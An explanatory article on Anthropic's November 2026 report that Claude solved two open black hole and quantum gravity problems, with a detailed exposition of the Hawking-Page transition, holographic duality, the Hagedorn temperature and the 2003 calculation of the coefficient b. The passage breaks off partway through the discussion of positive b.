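# Claude's November 2026 results on black holes and quantum gravity

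## What Anthropic reported, and the physics needed to follow it

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Both concern black holes and quantum gravity, a theory not yet found that would unite general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, with quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and particles. The first of the two preprints (papers made public before a journal accepts them) is dated 7 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026), and credits an internal Claude model without a version number. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the two solutions among the model's results in prerelease testing, alongside the design of three working electronic devices and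 a 30-hour formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The commentator Mowshowitz linked to both preprints on 16 November in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Anthropic published its full account, *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026), the next day. Both preprints are on Hexagon, a repository for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

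The first result completes a calculation that a group of physicists set out in 2003 but never finished. Claude found that a gauge theory, the type of theory that describes forces between elementary particles, changes phase abruptly as it heats up, even when its particles interact only weakly.

The second result concerns the modular bootstrap, a method that uses a symmetry to rule out candidate theories of quantum gravity. Claude found the exact limit of the simplest version of the method, which uses the energies of a theory's states but not their spins.

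The two results connect to black holes through holographic duality, an equivalence between theories of gravity and theories without gravity, though neither statement mentions black holes. Under this duality, the first result bears on how a black hole forms in a hot gas, and the second on how heavy the lightest new object in a theory of gravity can be. *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* (2026), a paper from the month before, calls finding this upper limit the "flagship question" of the modular bootstrap. Both results therefore concern quantum gravity, although some press reports make the connection only for the first. For example, *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems* (Reed, 2026) explains only one of the problems.

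### Why general relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together

In general relativity, matter and energy bend spacetime, and gravity is the effect of that bending. Each arrangement of matter corresponds to one definite geometry. In quantum mechanics, however, an electron need not have a definite position. It can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of "here" and "there". General relativity has no rule for the gravitational field of an electron in that state.

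The natural remedy is to let the geometry be in superposition too. Physicists successfully did the equivalent for the other forces. The physicist Matt von Hippel explains in *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons) that electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces all fit a type of theory that Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954, and that gravity is the only force that does not.

One reason for the difference is that gravity gets stronger as energy increases. Two colliding particles of energy E interact gravitationally with a strength of roughly (E/E_P)², where E_P, the Planck energy, is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ gigaelectronvolts (one gigaelectronvolt is about the energy in the mass of a proton). For any particle that a laboratory can produce, this strength is close to zero. But a quantum calculation adds up contributions from intermediate states of every energy, and for gravity these contributions grow without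 limit. Each further step of the approximation produces new infinities, which physicists can absorb only by adding new constants whose values would have to come from experiments. The theory would need infinitely many of these constants, so it loses its power to predict.

Another route starts from all of general relativity and turns its variables into quantum operators, the mathematical objects that stand for measurable quantities. Oppenheim (2026) describes the obstacles to this in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*. The order of two operators in a product matters in quantum theory but not in the classical theory, so one classical theory leads to several inequivalent quantum ones. A worse problem is that the Hamiltonian, the operator that normally generates change in time, has to give zero on every allowed state, so nothing evolves. The finished theory also isn't guaranteed to turn back into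 general relativity for large objects. Oppenheim defends a competing approach, but these obstacles have long been known, and he says the original programme stalled in the 1980s.

### Why black holes are the test case

For most purposes, physicists can avoid the conflict by treating matter with quantum mechanics and letting it move through a classical spacetime, an approximation called semiclassical gravity. It should hold even at the horizon of a very large black hole, the surface beyond which nothing can return. MIT Physics (2023) compares the horizon of the giant black hole in the galaxy M87 with the space between the Sun and Mercury. If gravity had strong quantum effects at that horizon, it would also have them between the Sun and Mercury, where observations fit the theory very well without them.

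In the 1970s Stephen Hawking used this approximation to show that a black hole glows like any warm body. In natural units, which set the speed of light, Planck's constant and Boltzmann's constant to one, its temperature is T = κ/2π, where κ is the strength of gravity at the horizon. A black hole of mass M without spin or charge has κ = 1/(4GM), with G for Newton's constant, and so

T = 1/(8πGM).

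A heavier black hole is therefore colder. One with the mass of the Sun is about 0.00000006 degrees above absolute zero. That is far colder than the microwave radiation that fills the universe, and no telescope could detect the black hole's glow.

Anything with a temperature and an energy also has an entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look alike from outside. The black hole's entropy follows from its temperature in two lines. When a body at temperature T takes in a small amount of energy dM, its entropy rises by dM/T, here 8πGM dM. Adding this up from zero to M gives S = 4πGM². The horizon has radius 2GM and hence area A = 16πG²M², and the entropy becomes

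S = A/4G.

This formula, named after Jacob Bekenstein and Hawking, is odd in two ways. First, a black hole's entropy grows with the area of its surface, rather than with volume as a gas's does, as if everything inside were recorded on the boundary. Second, the entropy is huge. For a black hole of the Sun's mass, S is about 10⁷⁷, and the number of arrangements is the exponential of that. Yet in general relativity a black hole has no parts to arrange, and its mass, spin and charge determine it completely.

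A theory of quantum gravity should identify and count those arrangements, and get A/4G. This is the first of three quick checks that Oppenheim proposes for any candidate theory. He applied it to a paper of 25 November 2026 by a Stanford physicist, who had worked out part of the paper with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. *Einstein, mécanique quantique et trous noirs* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that the physicist claims to have recovered the Bekenstein–Hawking formula. Oppenheim objects that the paper derives the entropy from an older mathematical argument and never counts any states. Getting the right formula is the easier part, since Hawking's own method already gives it without a quantum theory of gravity.

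The glow carries energy away, and in the end the black hole disappears and leaves only radiation. Symmetry's *Has the black hole information paradox evaporated?* recounts that, in the calculations of the 1970s, this radiation held almost no information about what had fallen in. But in quantum mechanics the present state of a system determines its whole past and future, so information cannot vanish. By 2020 theorists had found effects within semiclassical gravity that Hawking had left out and that let information escape from a very old black hole, though Quanta Magazine's *The Most Famous Paradox in Physics Nears Its End* (2020) adds that they could not yet explain exactly how it gets out. *Do black holes destroy information?* (Cooper, 2026) still describes the problem as a paradox. Claude's results do not address it directly, but it is a large part of why physicists who want to understand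 quantum gravity keep returning to black holes.

### Anti-de Sitter space

A black hole in ordinary empty space is hard to treat with thermodynamics because, by the formula for T, it gets hotter as it loses energy. Even when it is surrounded by radiation at its own temperature, the balance is unstable. A black hole that emits slightly more than it absorbs heats up, emits even more, and continues towards evaporation, while one that absorbs slightly more than it emits cools and keeps growing. Physicists therefore want a box around a black hole to describe it in equilibrium.

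Anti-de Sitter space (AdS) supplies the box without any walls. It is the curved spacetime that general relativity gives when empty space has a negative cosmological constant, roughly a negative energy of its own. Astronomers measure a positive cosmological constant, so AdS is not a model of the actual universe. Its curvature has a characteristic length L, and at a distance r from the centre the factor 1 + r²/L² governs how clocks and rulers compare with those at the centre. The factor keeps growing outwards, which works like a hill that gets steeper all the way up. A particle with mass always falls back, whatever its speed. Light does get to the edge, although the edge is infinitely far away, and it does so in a finite time by a clock at the centre:

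t = ∫₀^∞ dr / (1 + r²/L²) = πL/2.

If the edge reflects, the light returns after a time πL. A hot gas in AdS therefore stays together around the centre, and a black hole can be in equilibrium with its own radiation. The notes *Hawking–Page transition* use this equilibrium to compare the two states, gas and black hole, at the same temperature. Padhi (2017), in *Blackhole Thermodynamics and Hawking-Page Phase Transition*, calculates that a black hole below a critical size is unstable and evaporates into radiation. Large black holes behave more like ordinary matter and get hotter as they gain energy.

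So at a given temperature, two things could fill the box. Choosing between them takes some thermodynamics, and both of Claude's problems use the same few definitions.

### Partition functions and phase transitions

The partition function is a sum over all the states of a system, with less weight for states of higher energy:

Z(T) = Σ e^(−E/T).

At low temperature, only the states with the least energy contribute much to Z. As T rises, more states contribute. The free energy is F = −T log Z, which also equals E − TS, where E is now the average energy. A system at a fixed temperature settles into the phase with the lowest free energy. Low energy and high entropy both reduce F, and the effect of entropy grows with temperature. A large black hole has far more energy than a gas of particles in AdS, but it also has far more possible arrangements, and therefore more entropy. Above some temperature,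 the black hole must have the lower free energy.

The first of Claude's results depends on how the system changes phase. Water can do this in two ways. At ordinary pressure it boils at 100 °C, where liquid and steam are distinct phases with equal free energy. If you plot F against T for each phase, the two lines cross at that temperature. The system follows the lower line, so the slope of F changes suddenly at the crossing. The slope is minus the entropy, so the entropy jumps, which requires heat. Turning a kilogram of water at 100 °C into steam takes about 2.26 million joules, more than five times what it takes to warm the same kilogram from freezing to boiling, and the temperature stays constant throughout. The volume increases by a factor of about 1,600. Physicists call a change with such a jump a first-order transition. The two phases can exist side by side, and a careful experimenter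 can heat the liquid somewhat past its boiling point before it turns to steam.

The jump shrinks as the pressure rises and disappears at water's critical point, about 218 atmospheres and 374 °C. Liquid and steam become indistinguishable there, so no extra heat is needed to get from one to the other. In this continuous transition, the slope of F no longer jumps, though the rate at which it changes still behaves strangely.

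EconoTimes reports that the physicists who set out the calculation in 2003 had narrowed their gauge theory's behaviour to either one first-order transition or two continuous ones. Which of these occurs depends on the sign of a number, b. Claude calculated a negative value, which means there is one first-order transition.

Every term in Z changes smoothly with temperature, and so does the sum if the volume and the number of ingredients are both finite. A real jump therefore requires infinitely many ingredients. A kettle of water has finitely many molecules, but enough that nobody can tell the difference. In a gauge theory, the particles carry N kinds of charge, called "colours". When N goes to infinity, which is also the limit in which gravity appears, the theory can have a sharp transition even in a small closed space.

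### Conformal field theory and holographic duality

A conformal field theory (CFT) is a quantum field theory that looks the same at every length scale. Water at its critical point has a similar property. It turns milky as droplets and bubbles of every size come and go, and an enlarged picture of a small patch looks statistically like a picture of a large one. Some CFTs describe real materials at their critical points. Others, including certain gauge theories, interest physicists for other reasons, most importantly holographic duality.

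In 1997, Juan Maldacena proposed the first example, in which a theory of gravity in AdS and a particular CFT without gravity on the boundary of that AdS are two descriptions of the same theory. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the interior, which is why the idea is compared to a hologram, a flat plate that holds a three-dimensional image. It is much less odd that black hole entropy is proportional to area if a theory on the boundary can describe the interior. In thermodynamics, the equivalence means that the two partition functions are equal, so whatever can happen to one system as it heats up must also happen to the other.

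| In AdS, with gravity | On the boundary, without gravity |
|---|---|
| Spacetime with one extra dimension | CFT |
| Energy of an object | Energy of the matching state |
| Weak quantum effects of gravity (small G) | Many degrees of freedom: large N in a gauge theory, large central charge c in a two-dimensional CFT |
| Smooth spacetime, with strings much shorter than L | Strong interactions: large 't Hooft coupling λ |
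| Hot gas of particles | Low-temperature phase, free energy of order one |
| Large black hole | High-temperature phase, free energy of order N² |
| Black hole entropy A/4G | Logarithm of the number of states |
| Hawking–Page transition, from gas to black hole | Deconfinement transition |

The central charge c measures how many degrees of freedom a two-dimensional CFT has, much as N² does for a gauge theory. In the best-studied case, with a five-dimensional AdS, L³/G equals 2N²/π. A large N therefore means a small G, and the entropy A/4G of a black hole of fixed size in units of L grows as N². This is why the free energies in the lower half of the table match.

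The 't Hooft coupling λ is the effective strength of the interactions when N is large. In string theory, where particles are tiny vibrating strings, λ is the fourth power of the ratio of L to the length of a string. If λ is large, the strings are short and look like points moving through a smooth spacetime, and general relativity is a good approximation. *Generalized Hawking-Page transitions* (2019) gives large N and strong coupling in the CFT as the typical conditions for using classical gravity. If λ is small, a string is as long as the whole curved region is wide, and the shape of spacetime has little meaning. Reed describes the same obstacle, saying that the calculation on the gravity side becomes impossible as the model universe shrinks towards the scale where spacetime has no definite shape, while the CFT side remains computable in principle.

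This trade-off makes the duality useful but hard to test. At strong coupling, physicists can learn about a gauge theory by studying black holes. At weak coupling, they can calculate in the gauge theory, and the result describes gravity under conditions where general relativity gives no answer. Nobody has a general proof of the duality. The evidence for it is that physicists have computed many quantities on both sides, usually with the help of extra symmetry, and the results have agreed.

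Claude's two problems use the duality in different dimensions. The first starts from a gauge theory with three dimensions of space and one of time, and its gravity is in five-dimensional AdS. The second starts from a CFT with one dimension of space and one of time, so its gravity has only two dimensions of space. This much simpler setting has black holes but no gravitational waves.

### Why progress in quantum gravity has been slow

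The first obstacle is experimental. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, collides protons at about 14,000 gigaelectronvolts. The Planck energy is nearly 10¹⁵ times higher, and no foreseeable machine will reach it. Astronomical observations don't help much either, because the horizons that telescopes can study belong to large black holes, where by the argument from M87 the quantum effects of gravity should be tiny. Theorists of quantum gravity have worked for decades without the measurements that eventually rule out wrong ideas in most of physics, and several incompatible approaches have developed side by side.

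That leaves calculation, but few quantities have both an exact definition and a feasible way to compute them. In several approaches, physicists still disagree about the basic equations. Where they do agree, as with string theory in AdS, the equations are usually tractable only when spacetime is smooth and general relativity already gives the main answer. Oppenheim adds that mathematicians can now have a computer check every step of a proof, while physicists have no such tool for deciding whether a proposed theory describes nature.

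Working on the boundary side of the duality avoids part of this difficulty, because a person or a program can solve some problems there without first settling what quantum gravity is. A weakly interacting gauge theory has definite rules, and b is a definite number, although nobody since 2003 had done enough work to calculate it. The modular bootstrap problem in *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* is more purely mathematical. It is a problem about functions, with consequences for CFTs and, through them, for gravity.

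## How black hole formation appears as a phase transition in a gauge theory

Anthropic describes Claude's first result under the heading "The Hawking-Page transition". This is the sudden change in anti-de Sitter space from a gas of particles to a large black hole as the temperature rises. Hawking and Page found it in four-dimensional spacetime in *Thermodynamics of black holes in anti-de Sitter space* (1983). In 1998, Witten extended the calculation to any number of dimensions in *Anti-de Sitter Space, Thermal Phase Transition, And Confinement In Gauge Theories* and explained what the transition means for a gauge theory. Claude's problem concerns the five-dimensional case.

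### From hot gas to black hole

A black hole of mass M lowers the factor 1 + r²/L² that governs clocks and rulers in AdS:

f(r) = 1 + r²/L² − 8GM/(3πr²).

The horizon lies at the radius r₊ where f reaches zero.

To get the black hole's temperature from its geometry, physicists use a formal likeness between heat and time. In the partition function each state has the weight e^(−E/T), while in quantum mechanics a state of energy E evolves by the factor e^(−iEt). A hot system therefore behaves like one whose time is imaginary and runs around a circle of length 1/T. In AdS without a black hole the circle can have any length. Around a black hole, however, the circle shrinks towards the horizon and closes there, so that distance and time together form a surface shaped like a cigar, with the horizon at its rounded tip. The tip is smooth for only one length of the circle. For any other length it is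 a sharp cone, which is not a solution of Einstein's equations. The smooth case gives

T = r₊/(πL²) + 1/(2πr₊).

For a small black hole the second term dominates, and the temperature falls as the black hole grows, as it does in ordinary empty space. For a large one the first term dominates, and the temperature rises with size. The temperature reaches its minimum of √2/(πL), or about 0.450/L, at r₊ = L/√2. A gas colder than this cannot be in equilibrium with any black hole. At every higher temperature there are two possible black holes, one with a radius smaller than L/√2 and one with a larger radius.

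The smaller black hole is unstable, like one in ordinary empty space, because it cools as it grows. The larger one is stable because extra energy makes it hotter, so it radiates the excess back.

This does not yet mean that the larger black hole forms, because the gas is stable too. The phase with the lower free energy wins, and to a first approximation the free energy of a spacetime is T times its classical action, a quantity that here is proportional to the volume of the spacetime. Both volumes are infinite. Witten, following Hawking and Page, cuts both spacetimes off at the same large radius, adjusts the time circles so that they have equal length there, subtracts one volume from the other and then moves the cutoff out to infinity. The difference stays finite. In five dimensions the black hole's free energy, measured from that of AdS without a black hole, comes out as

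F = (π/8G) r₊² (1 − r₊²/L²).

The same formula follows from F = E − TS with the Bekenstein–Hawking entropy. The gas has a small free energy of its own, but without the factor 1/G, which is huge when quantum effects are weak. So the gas wins when F is positive and the black hole wins when F is negative. F changes sign at r₊ = L, where the temperature is

T = 1/(πL) + 1/(2πL) = 3/(2πL) ≈ 0.477/L.

With L³/G = 2N²/π, the free energies at a few temperatures are as follows, with radii in units of L and free energies in units of N²/L.

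| Temperature × L | Small black hole: radius | Small black hole: free energy | Large black hole: radius | Large black hole: free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.450 | 0.71 | +0.063 | 0.71 | +0.063 |
| 0.477 | 0.50 | +0.047 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.500 | 0.44 | +0.040 | 1.13 | −0.086 |
| 0.600 | 0.32 | +0.023 | 1.57 | −0.889 |

The small black hole has a positive free energy at every temperature and is never the preferred phase. It marks the top of the barrier between the two stable phases, and a gas must cross that barrier to collapse into a large black hole.

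The table also shows why the transition is sudden. As the temperature rises, the first black hole to be thermodynamically favored over the gas already has a horizon radius equal to the curvature radius of the space, rather than starting tiny and growing. At that temperature the entropy jumps from order one to πN², and the system absorbs a latent heat of 3N²/(2L), just as water absorbs heat when it turns into steam.

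Small black holes do appear when the energy in the box is fixed instead of the temperature. Aharony, Marsano and colleagues, in *The Hagedorn/Deconfinement Phase Transition in Weakly Coupled Large N Gauge Theories*, list what fills the box in string theory as the energy rises. At first it holds a gas of gravitons and their partners. Above an energy of about λ^(5/2), in units of 1/L, most of the energy goes into long vibrating strings, and above about N²/λ^(7/4) small black holes replace the strings. When the energy reaches order N², the black hole is as wide as the space and becomes one of the large, stable ones. If a heat bath fixes the temperature instead, only the graviton gas and the large black holes from this sequence appear.

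### N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory

N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, the other side of the duality, is a relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force. It has N colours instead of three, and more types of particle: gluons, which carry the force; six scalars, which have no spin; and four kinds of fermion, the class of particle that includes the electron. Each type comes in about N² colour versions, which theorists arrange in an N×N matrix. "Super" stands for supersymmetry, which exchanges fermions with the other particles. The 4 is the number of these symmetries, not the number of colours.

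The strength of the strong nuclear interaction depends on the energy of the particles, but in the N=4 theory the supersymmetries keep the interaction strength the same at all energies. The theory is therefore a CFT, and a theorist can set the strength to any value. Its dual is string theory in a ten-dimensional space, five-dimensional AdS times a five-sphere of the same radius. The symmetry that rotates the six scalars into one another is the symmetry of that five-sphere.

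With N colours, a gluon can split into two others in about N ways, so each further order of perturbation theory brings a factor of λ = g²N, the 't Hooft coupling, instead of g² alone. The large-N limit sends N to infinity while keeping λ fixed. In the dual string theory, the strength with which strings split and join is proportional to 1/N, so strings stop interacting in this limit, whatever the value of λ.

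In infinite flat space, this theory cannot have a phase transition because it has no length scale of its own, which makes all temperatures above zero equivalent. Witten puts the theory on a three-dimensional sphere of radius R, which is also the shape of the boundary of five-dimensional AdS. The radius provides a length scale, so a transition can occur at a particular value of TR. A sharp transition also requires infinite N because the sphere is finite. Since the theory looks the same at every scale, we can choose units in which R equals L and directly compare temperatures in the gauge theory and in AdS.

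### Deconfinement and the Polyakov loop

Protons consist of quarks and gluons, which nobody has ever isolated because the strong force confines them to combinations with no net colour. At around two trillion degrees, confinement ends and matter becomes a plasma of quarks and gluons. When the number of colours, N, is large, the two phases have clearly different free energies. The number of kinds of colourless combination does not depend on N, so a gas of them has a free energy of order one. The plasma has about N² kinds of freely moving particle, so its free energy is of order N².

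The gas and the black hole in AdS have free energies of these same sizes. The duality requires the gauge theory on the sphere to have a transition at T = 3/(2πR) when λ is large. Witten identified this transition with deconfinement.

The behaviour at high temperature supports him. In a CFT with three dimensions of space, the entropy of a hot gas must grow as T³. The horizon of a large black hole has an area proportional to r₊³, and r₊ is proportional to T, so the area law gives the same growth. The coefficients are also close. Aharony and colleagues quote the free energy of the hot phase in flat space as −(π²/6)N²T⁴ per unit volume when there is no interaction (λ = 0). When the interaction is infinitely strong (infinite λ), they quote three quarters of that, which matches the black hole formula above.

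The term "deconfinement" is only partly accurate here. On a sphere, the lines of force that leave a colour charge can end only on another charge, so the total colour must be zero at any strength of interaction. Witten points out that the low free energy of the cold phase follows from this constraint and "has nothing to do with confinement". Two opposite test charges in the cold phase attract each other much as electric charges do, without the unbreakable bond that holds quarks in a proton. The hot phase, however, is a real plasma, which screens the charges from each other at a distance.

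There is a second test for the phase, the Polyakov loop, which works more directly than the free energy. Put one motionless quark into the hot system and follow it once around the circle of imaginary time. The gauge field turns its colour by an N×N matrix U, and the Polyakov loop is the average

P = (1/N) tr U.

The expectation value of P is e^(−F_q/T), where F_q is the free energy that the extra quark adds. It is zero in a confining phase, where F_q is infinite, and nonzero in a plasma, where F_q is finite. This makes it an order parameter, a quantity that vanishes in one phase but not in the other. On the sphere, however, a single quark is not allowed in either phase, so the average of P always vanishes. Aharony and colleagues instead use the average of |P|², which is zero only in the cold phase.

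In the gravity description, the quark is the end of a string on the boundary of AdS. As the quark goes around the time circle, the string must sweep out a surface whose only edge is that circle. In AdS without a black hole, the circle never shrinks to a point, so no such surface exists and P is zero. Around a black hole, the circle shrinks to a point at the horizon, so the cigar is such a surface and P is not zero. The order parameter for deconfinement in the gauge theory is therefore nonzero when the gravity side has a horizon.

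### What weak coupling does to spacetime

All of this relies on general relativity and therefore requires large λ. The radius of AdS, measured in string lengths, is roughly the fourth root of λ, so it shrinks slowly as λ falls. It is about ten string lengths at λ = 10,000, one at λ = 1, and a tenth of one at λ = 0.0001.

Measuring the shape of a space requires objects smaller than its features, and when strings interact as weakly as they do here, string theory has nothing smaller than a string. A string as long as the radius of curvature extends over the whole curved region at once rather than following a path through it, and its vibration cannot be separated from its motion. Distances below a string length, including the radius of the space itself, then lose their usual meaning.

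The particle energies also imply that general relativity is a good approximation only at large λ. The approximation works when gravitons and a few related particles are the only light particles, and all vibrating strings are far heavier. The lightest string vibration has an energy of about λ^(1/4)/L and the lowest graviton energy is about 1/L, so the gap between them is wide at large λ. As λ falls, the gap closes, and infinitely many kinds of particle that Einstein's equations leave out become as light as the graviton.

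So it is not obvious what a black hole would be at small λ. Aharony and colleagues admit that nobody understands the string theory dual to the weakly coupled theory. They propose calling a phase a black hole if the time circle can shrink to a point or, where there is no meaningful geometry, if P is not zero. They conjecture that deconfinement always corresponds to black hole formation in this wider sense. This definition extends the cases that physicists understand, and how far it applies to real black holes is a separate question. The gauge theory calculations, by contrast, get easier as λ gets smaller, and at λ = 0 one can do them by counting.

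### Counting the states of the free theory

Sundborg did the count in 1999 in *The Hagedorn transition, Deconfinement and N=4 SYM Theory*. He switched the interaction off but kept the rule that the total colour is zero, because that rule holds at any interaction strength above zero. Aharony and colleagues found the same results independently and learned of his paper only afterwards.

The first step is to list the states of one particle on the sphere, ignoring colour. Let x = e^(−1/(TR)), so that a state of energy E contributes x^(ER). A scalar has one state of energy 1/R, four of energy 2/R, nine of energy 3/R and so on, and these add up to x(1 + x)/(1 − x)³. There are six scalars. The gluons and the fermions have similar series, which start at energies 2/R and 3/(2R). Together they give

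z(x) = [6x(1 + x) + 6x² − 2x³ + 16x^(3/2)] / (1 − x)³.

The second step combines particles into colourless states. Each particle is a matrix, and the trace of a product of matrices has no colour. A trace is like a word whose letters are the one-particle states, or rather like a necklace, because moving the last letter to the front leaves the trace unchanged. There are about z^k/k necklaces with k letters, each with its thermal weight. The sum over all lengths is

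z + z²/2 + z³/3 + … = −log(1 − z),

which is infinite at z = 1. A simple case shows the reason. With just two letters of equal energy, the number of words doubles with every letter added, so the number of states grows exponentially with energy. The thermal weight e^(−E/T) shrinks exponentially, and at a high enough temperature it no longer shrinks fast enough to keep the sum finite. In general, if the number of states grows as e^(E/T_H), the partition function diverges above T_H, the Hagedorn temperature. Strings have the same growth, since a string can vibrate in exponentially many ways. The free gauge theory therefore has a spectrum like that of a string theory, although nobody put strings into it.

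Setting z(x) = 1 gives the Hagedorn temperature exactly. With y = √x, the equation becomes

1 − 9y² − 16y³ − 9y⁴ + y⁶ = 0.

The coefficients read the same in both directions, apart from the missing terms, so it helps to divide by y³ and write s = y + 1/y. This leaves s³ − 12s − 16 = 0, or (s − 4)(s + 2)² = 0. Only s = 4 corresponds to a positive temperature, and it gives y = 2 − √3. Hence

x = 7 − 4√3 ≈ 0.0718, T_H = 1/(2R log(2 + √3)) ≈ 0.380/R.

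At this temperature, the scalars contribute about 58% of z, the fermions 38% and the gluons less than 4%. The lightest states contribute most, and only the scalars have states at the lowest energy, 1/R.

For finite N the exponential growth must eventually stop, because traces of very long products are not independent of traces of shorter ones. For 2×2 matrices, for example, the traces of M and M² determine the trace of M³. With N colours, such relations become important at energies of order N². Above that, the number of states grows only as fast as for a gas of N² kinds of particle. The sphere can therefore get hotter than T_H, but in a different phase.

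To describe that phase, Sundborg and later Aharony and colleagues rewrite the whole partition function as an integral over the matrix U of the Polyakov loop. Its N eigenvalues are points on a circle. They repel one another at all temperatures, and the thermal particles add an attraction that gets stronger with heat. In the cold phase the points spread evenly around the circle and P is zero. The cost of bunching them a little, with u = |P|, is

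N² (1 − z(x)) u².

Below T_H this is positive, and the even spread is stable. At T_H it is zero, and every value of u from 0 to 1/2 has the same free energy. Just above T_H it is negative, and u jumps to 1/2. At T_H the free energy changes from order one to −0.988N²(T − T_H), so its slope jumps and the transition is first-order. Sundborg's main conclusion was that the Hagedorn and deconfinement temperatures of the free theory are identical.

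Before Sundborg's calculation, some theorists had started from strong coupling, added the first corrections from string theory and argued that the transition disappears at small λ. Sundborg found that it occurs even at λ = 0. He suggested that they had corrected the geometry but left out the effect of the many string states on the thermodynamics. The transition at zero coupling compares with the one at strong coupling as follows.

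| | Free theory, λ = 0 | Strong coupling, λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Transition temperature | 0.380/R | 0.477/R |
| Jump in entropy | 0.99 N² | 3.14 N² |
| Energy absorbed | 0.375 N²/R | 1.5 N²/R |
| Hagedorn temperature | 0.380/R | grows as λ^(1/4)/R |

The transition temperatures differ by only about a quarter, which is some evidence that a single transition persists at all couplings. The jumps are larger at strong coupling but of the same order in N. The Hagedorn temperatures behave quite differently.

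### Couplings in between

For most quantities in a gauge theory, nobody can calculate at intermediate λ. The Hagedorn temperature of the N=4 theory is an exception. At large N the theory is integrable, meaning that it has enough hidden symmetry for exact solutions, and the necklaces of the free theory turn into chains of spins like those in models of magnets. Harmark and Wilhelm used this in *The Hagedorn temperature of AdS5/CFT4 via integrability* (2017) to derive equations for T_H at any coupling. A year later Harmark and Wilhelm (2018), in *The Hagedorn temperature of AdS5/CFT4 at finite coupling*, reduced these infinitely many equations to a finite set and solved them. For weak coupling they found

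T_H R = 0.3797 + 0.7593g² − 4.368g⁴ + 37.23g⁶ + …, with g² = λ/(16π²).

The interaction therefore raises the Hagedorn temperature at weak coupling, by about 1.2% at λ = 1. For stronger coupling they solved the equations numerically, up to λ of about 1,650, and T_H kept rising. At the upper end it approaches 0.399√g, the value for strings in flat space. This is expected, because at large λ a string is much shorter than the radius of curvature and most of its vibrations are the same as in flat space. The agreement is a good test of the duality because the numbers come from a gauge theory calculation without strings.

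Ekhammar, Minahan and Thull (2023), in *The asymptotic form of the Hagedorn temperature in planar N=4 super Yang-Mills*, calculated more precisely how T_H approaches its flat-space value. They consider a string wound once around the time circle. Raising the temperature shortens the circle and makes the string lighter, until its mass reaches zero at T_H. The curvature of AdS holds the string near the centre as a spring would, which adds 1/(2π) to the flat-space value. They found two further terms by combining such calculations with a conjecture about the string's lowest energy. The numerical solution agrees closely with the conjecture, to about four parts in 100,000 for the less certain term, but they could not derive the shift in the string's energy from first principles. Their series gives T_H of about 0.53/R at λ = 100 and 0.80/R at λ = 1,000.

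In *Twisting the Hagedorn temperature in planar N=4 super Yang-Mills*, Ekhammar, Minahan and Thull (2025) let the hot system favour states with more charge or spin. They counted states at zero coupling and used string theory at strong coupling. For the case of a charge, they also solved the equations numerically in between, and the results again approach the string prediction.

Physicists know this theory's Hagedorn temperature, T_H, at practically every coupling, but at strong coupling it no longer marks a change of phase. By λ = 1,000, T_H is well above 0.477/R, the transition temperature predicted by general relativity, so the large black hole becomes the dominant phase long before the gas gets that hot. Ekhammar and colleagues note that T_H still describes how fast the number of states grows with energy.

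The two temperatures are equal at λ = 0 and far apart at large λ, but the integrability method cannot determine where they separate. It applies to necklaces that are short compared with N², whereas deconfinement depends on states with around N² letters, where the relations between traces matter. Near λ = 0, the behavior is sensitive to weak interactions because the free energy at T_H is the same for all values of u between 0 and 1/2. Any interaction, however weak, tilts this flat stretch, and the sign of b determines the direction.

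## The calculation left open since 2003 and its answer

Aharony and colleagues showed in 2003 that the sign of b determines which phase transitions a weakly coupled gauge theory undergoes as it heats up. If b is negative, the theory has a single first-order transition slightly below the Hagedorn temperature T_H, and if b is positive, it has two continuous transitions, one at T_H and one slightly above. In the same paper they wrote that they were calculating b for two theories, N=4 super-Yang–Mills and pure Yang–Mills, which has gluons but no scalars or fermions. They finished the pure Yang–Mills calculation in 2005. The N=4 calculation stayed open until Claude's preprint of November 2026.

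### The effective action

The partition function is an integral over the matrix U, with each U weighted by e^(−S). The effective action S includes the effects of all the gluons, scalars and fermions at temperature T for that U, and T times S is the corresponding free energy. Because S is proportional to N², the U with the lowest S dominates the integral when N is large, and so determines the phase of the theory.

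An N×N matrix has far too many entries to plot, but near T_H one number is enough. The density of eigenvalues around the circle is a sum of waves. The Polyakov loop P gives the strength of the wave with one crest, u₂ that of the wave with two crests, and so on. At T_H only the one-crest wave costs nothing, so all the others stay small. Turning all the eigenvalues around the circle together makes no difference to S, which therefore depends only on u, the size of P, and only through even powers:

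S = N² (m²u² + bu⁴).

The notation m² comes from the formula for a particle's mass, but here it can be negative. In the free theory it is the factor 1 − z(x), which changes sign at T_H. The interaction moves T_H a little but leaves this change of sign, and close to T_H

m² = K(T_H − T),

with a positive constant K. For the N=4 theory at zero coupling, the slope of z(x) gives KT_H = 3 log(2 + √3), or about 3.95.

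This expression for S holds only up to u = 1/2. With a single wave, the density at angle θ is proportional to 1 + 2u cos θ, and at u = 1/2 it falls to zero opposite the crest. Since a density cannot be negative, further bunching opens a gap, an arc of the circle without eigenvalues. S then has an extra positive term, which starts as (4/3)N²(u − 1/2)³ in a simplified model that Aharony and colleagues solve exactly. This term is tiny at first but grows fast enough to keep u close to 1/2 when the rest of S slopes gently downwards.

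### Positive b: two continuous transitions

Suppose b is positive. Below T_H both terms of S are positive, the minimum is at u = 0, and the eigenvalues spread evenly. Above T_H the first term is negative and the second still positive. The first dominates when u is small and the second when u is larger, so the minimum moves away from zero to

u² = K(T − T_H)/2b.

Just above T_H this is small, so the eigenvalues begin to bunch gradually. At the minimum, S equals −N²m⁴/4b, whose magnitude grows as the square of T − T_H. The free energy and its slope are therefore continuous at T_H, but the second derivative jumps, so the transition is second-order.

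As the temperature rises further, u grows until it reaches 1/2, at

T = T_H + b/2K.

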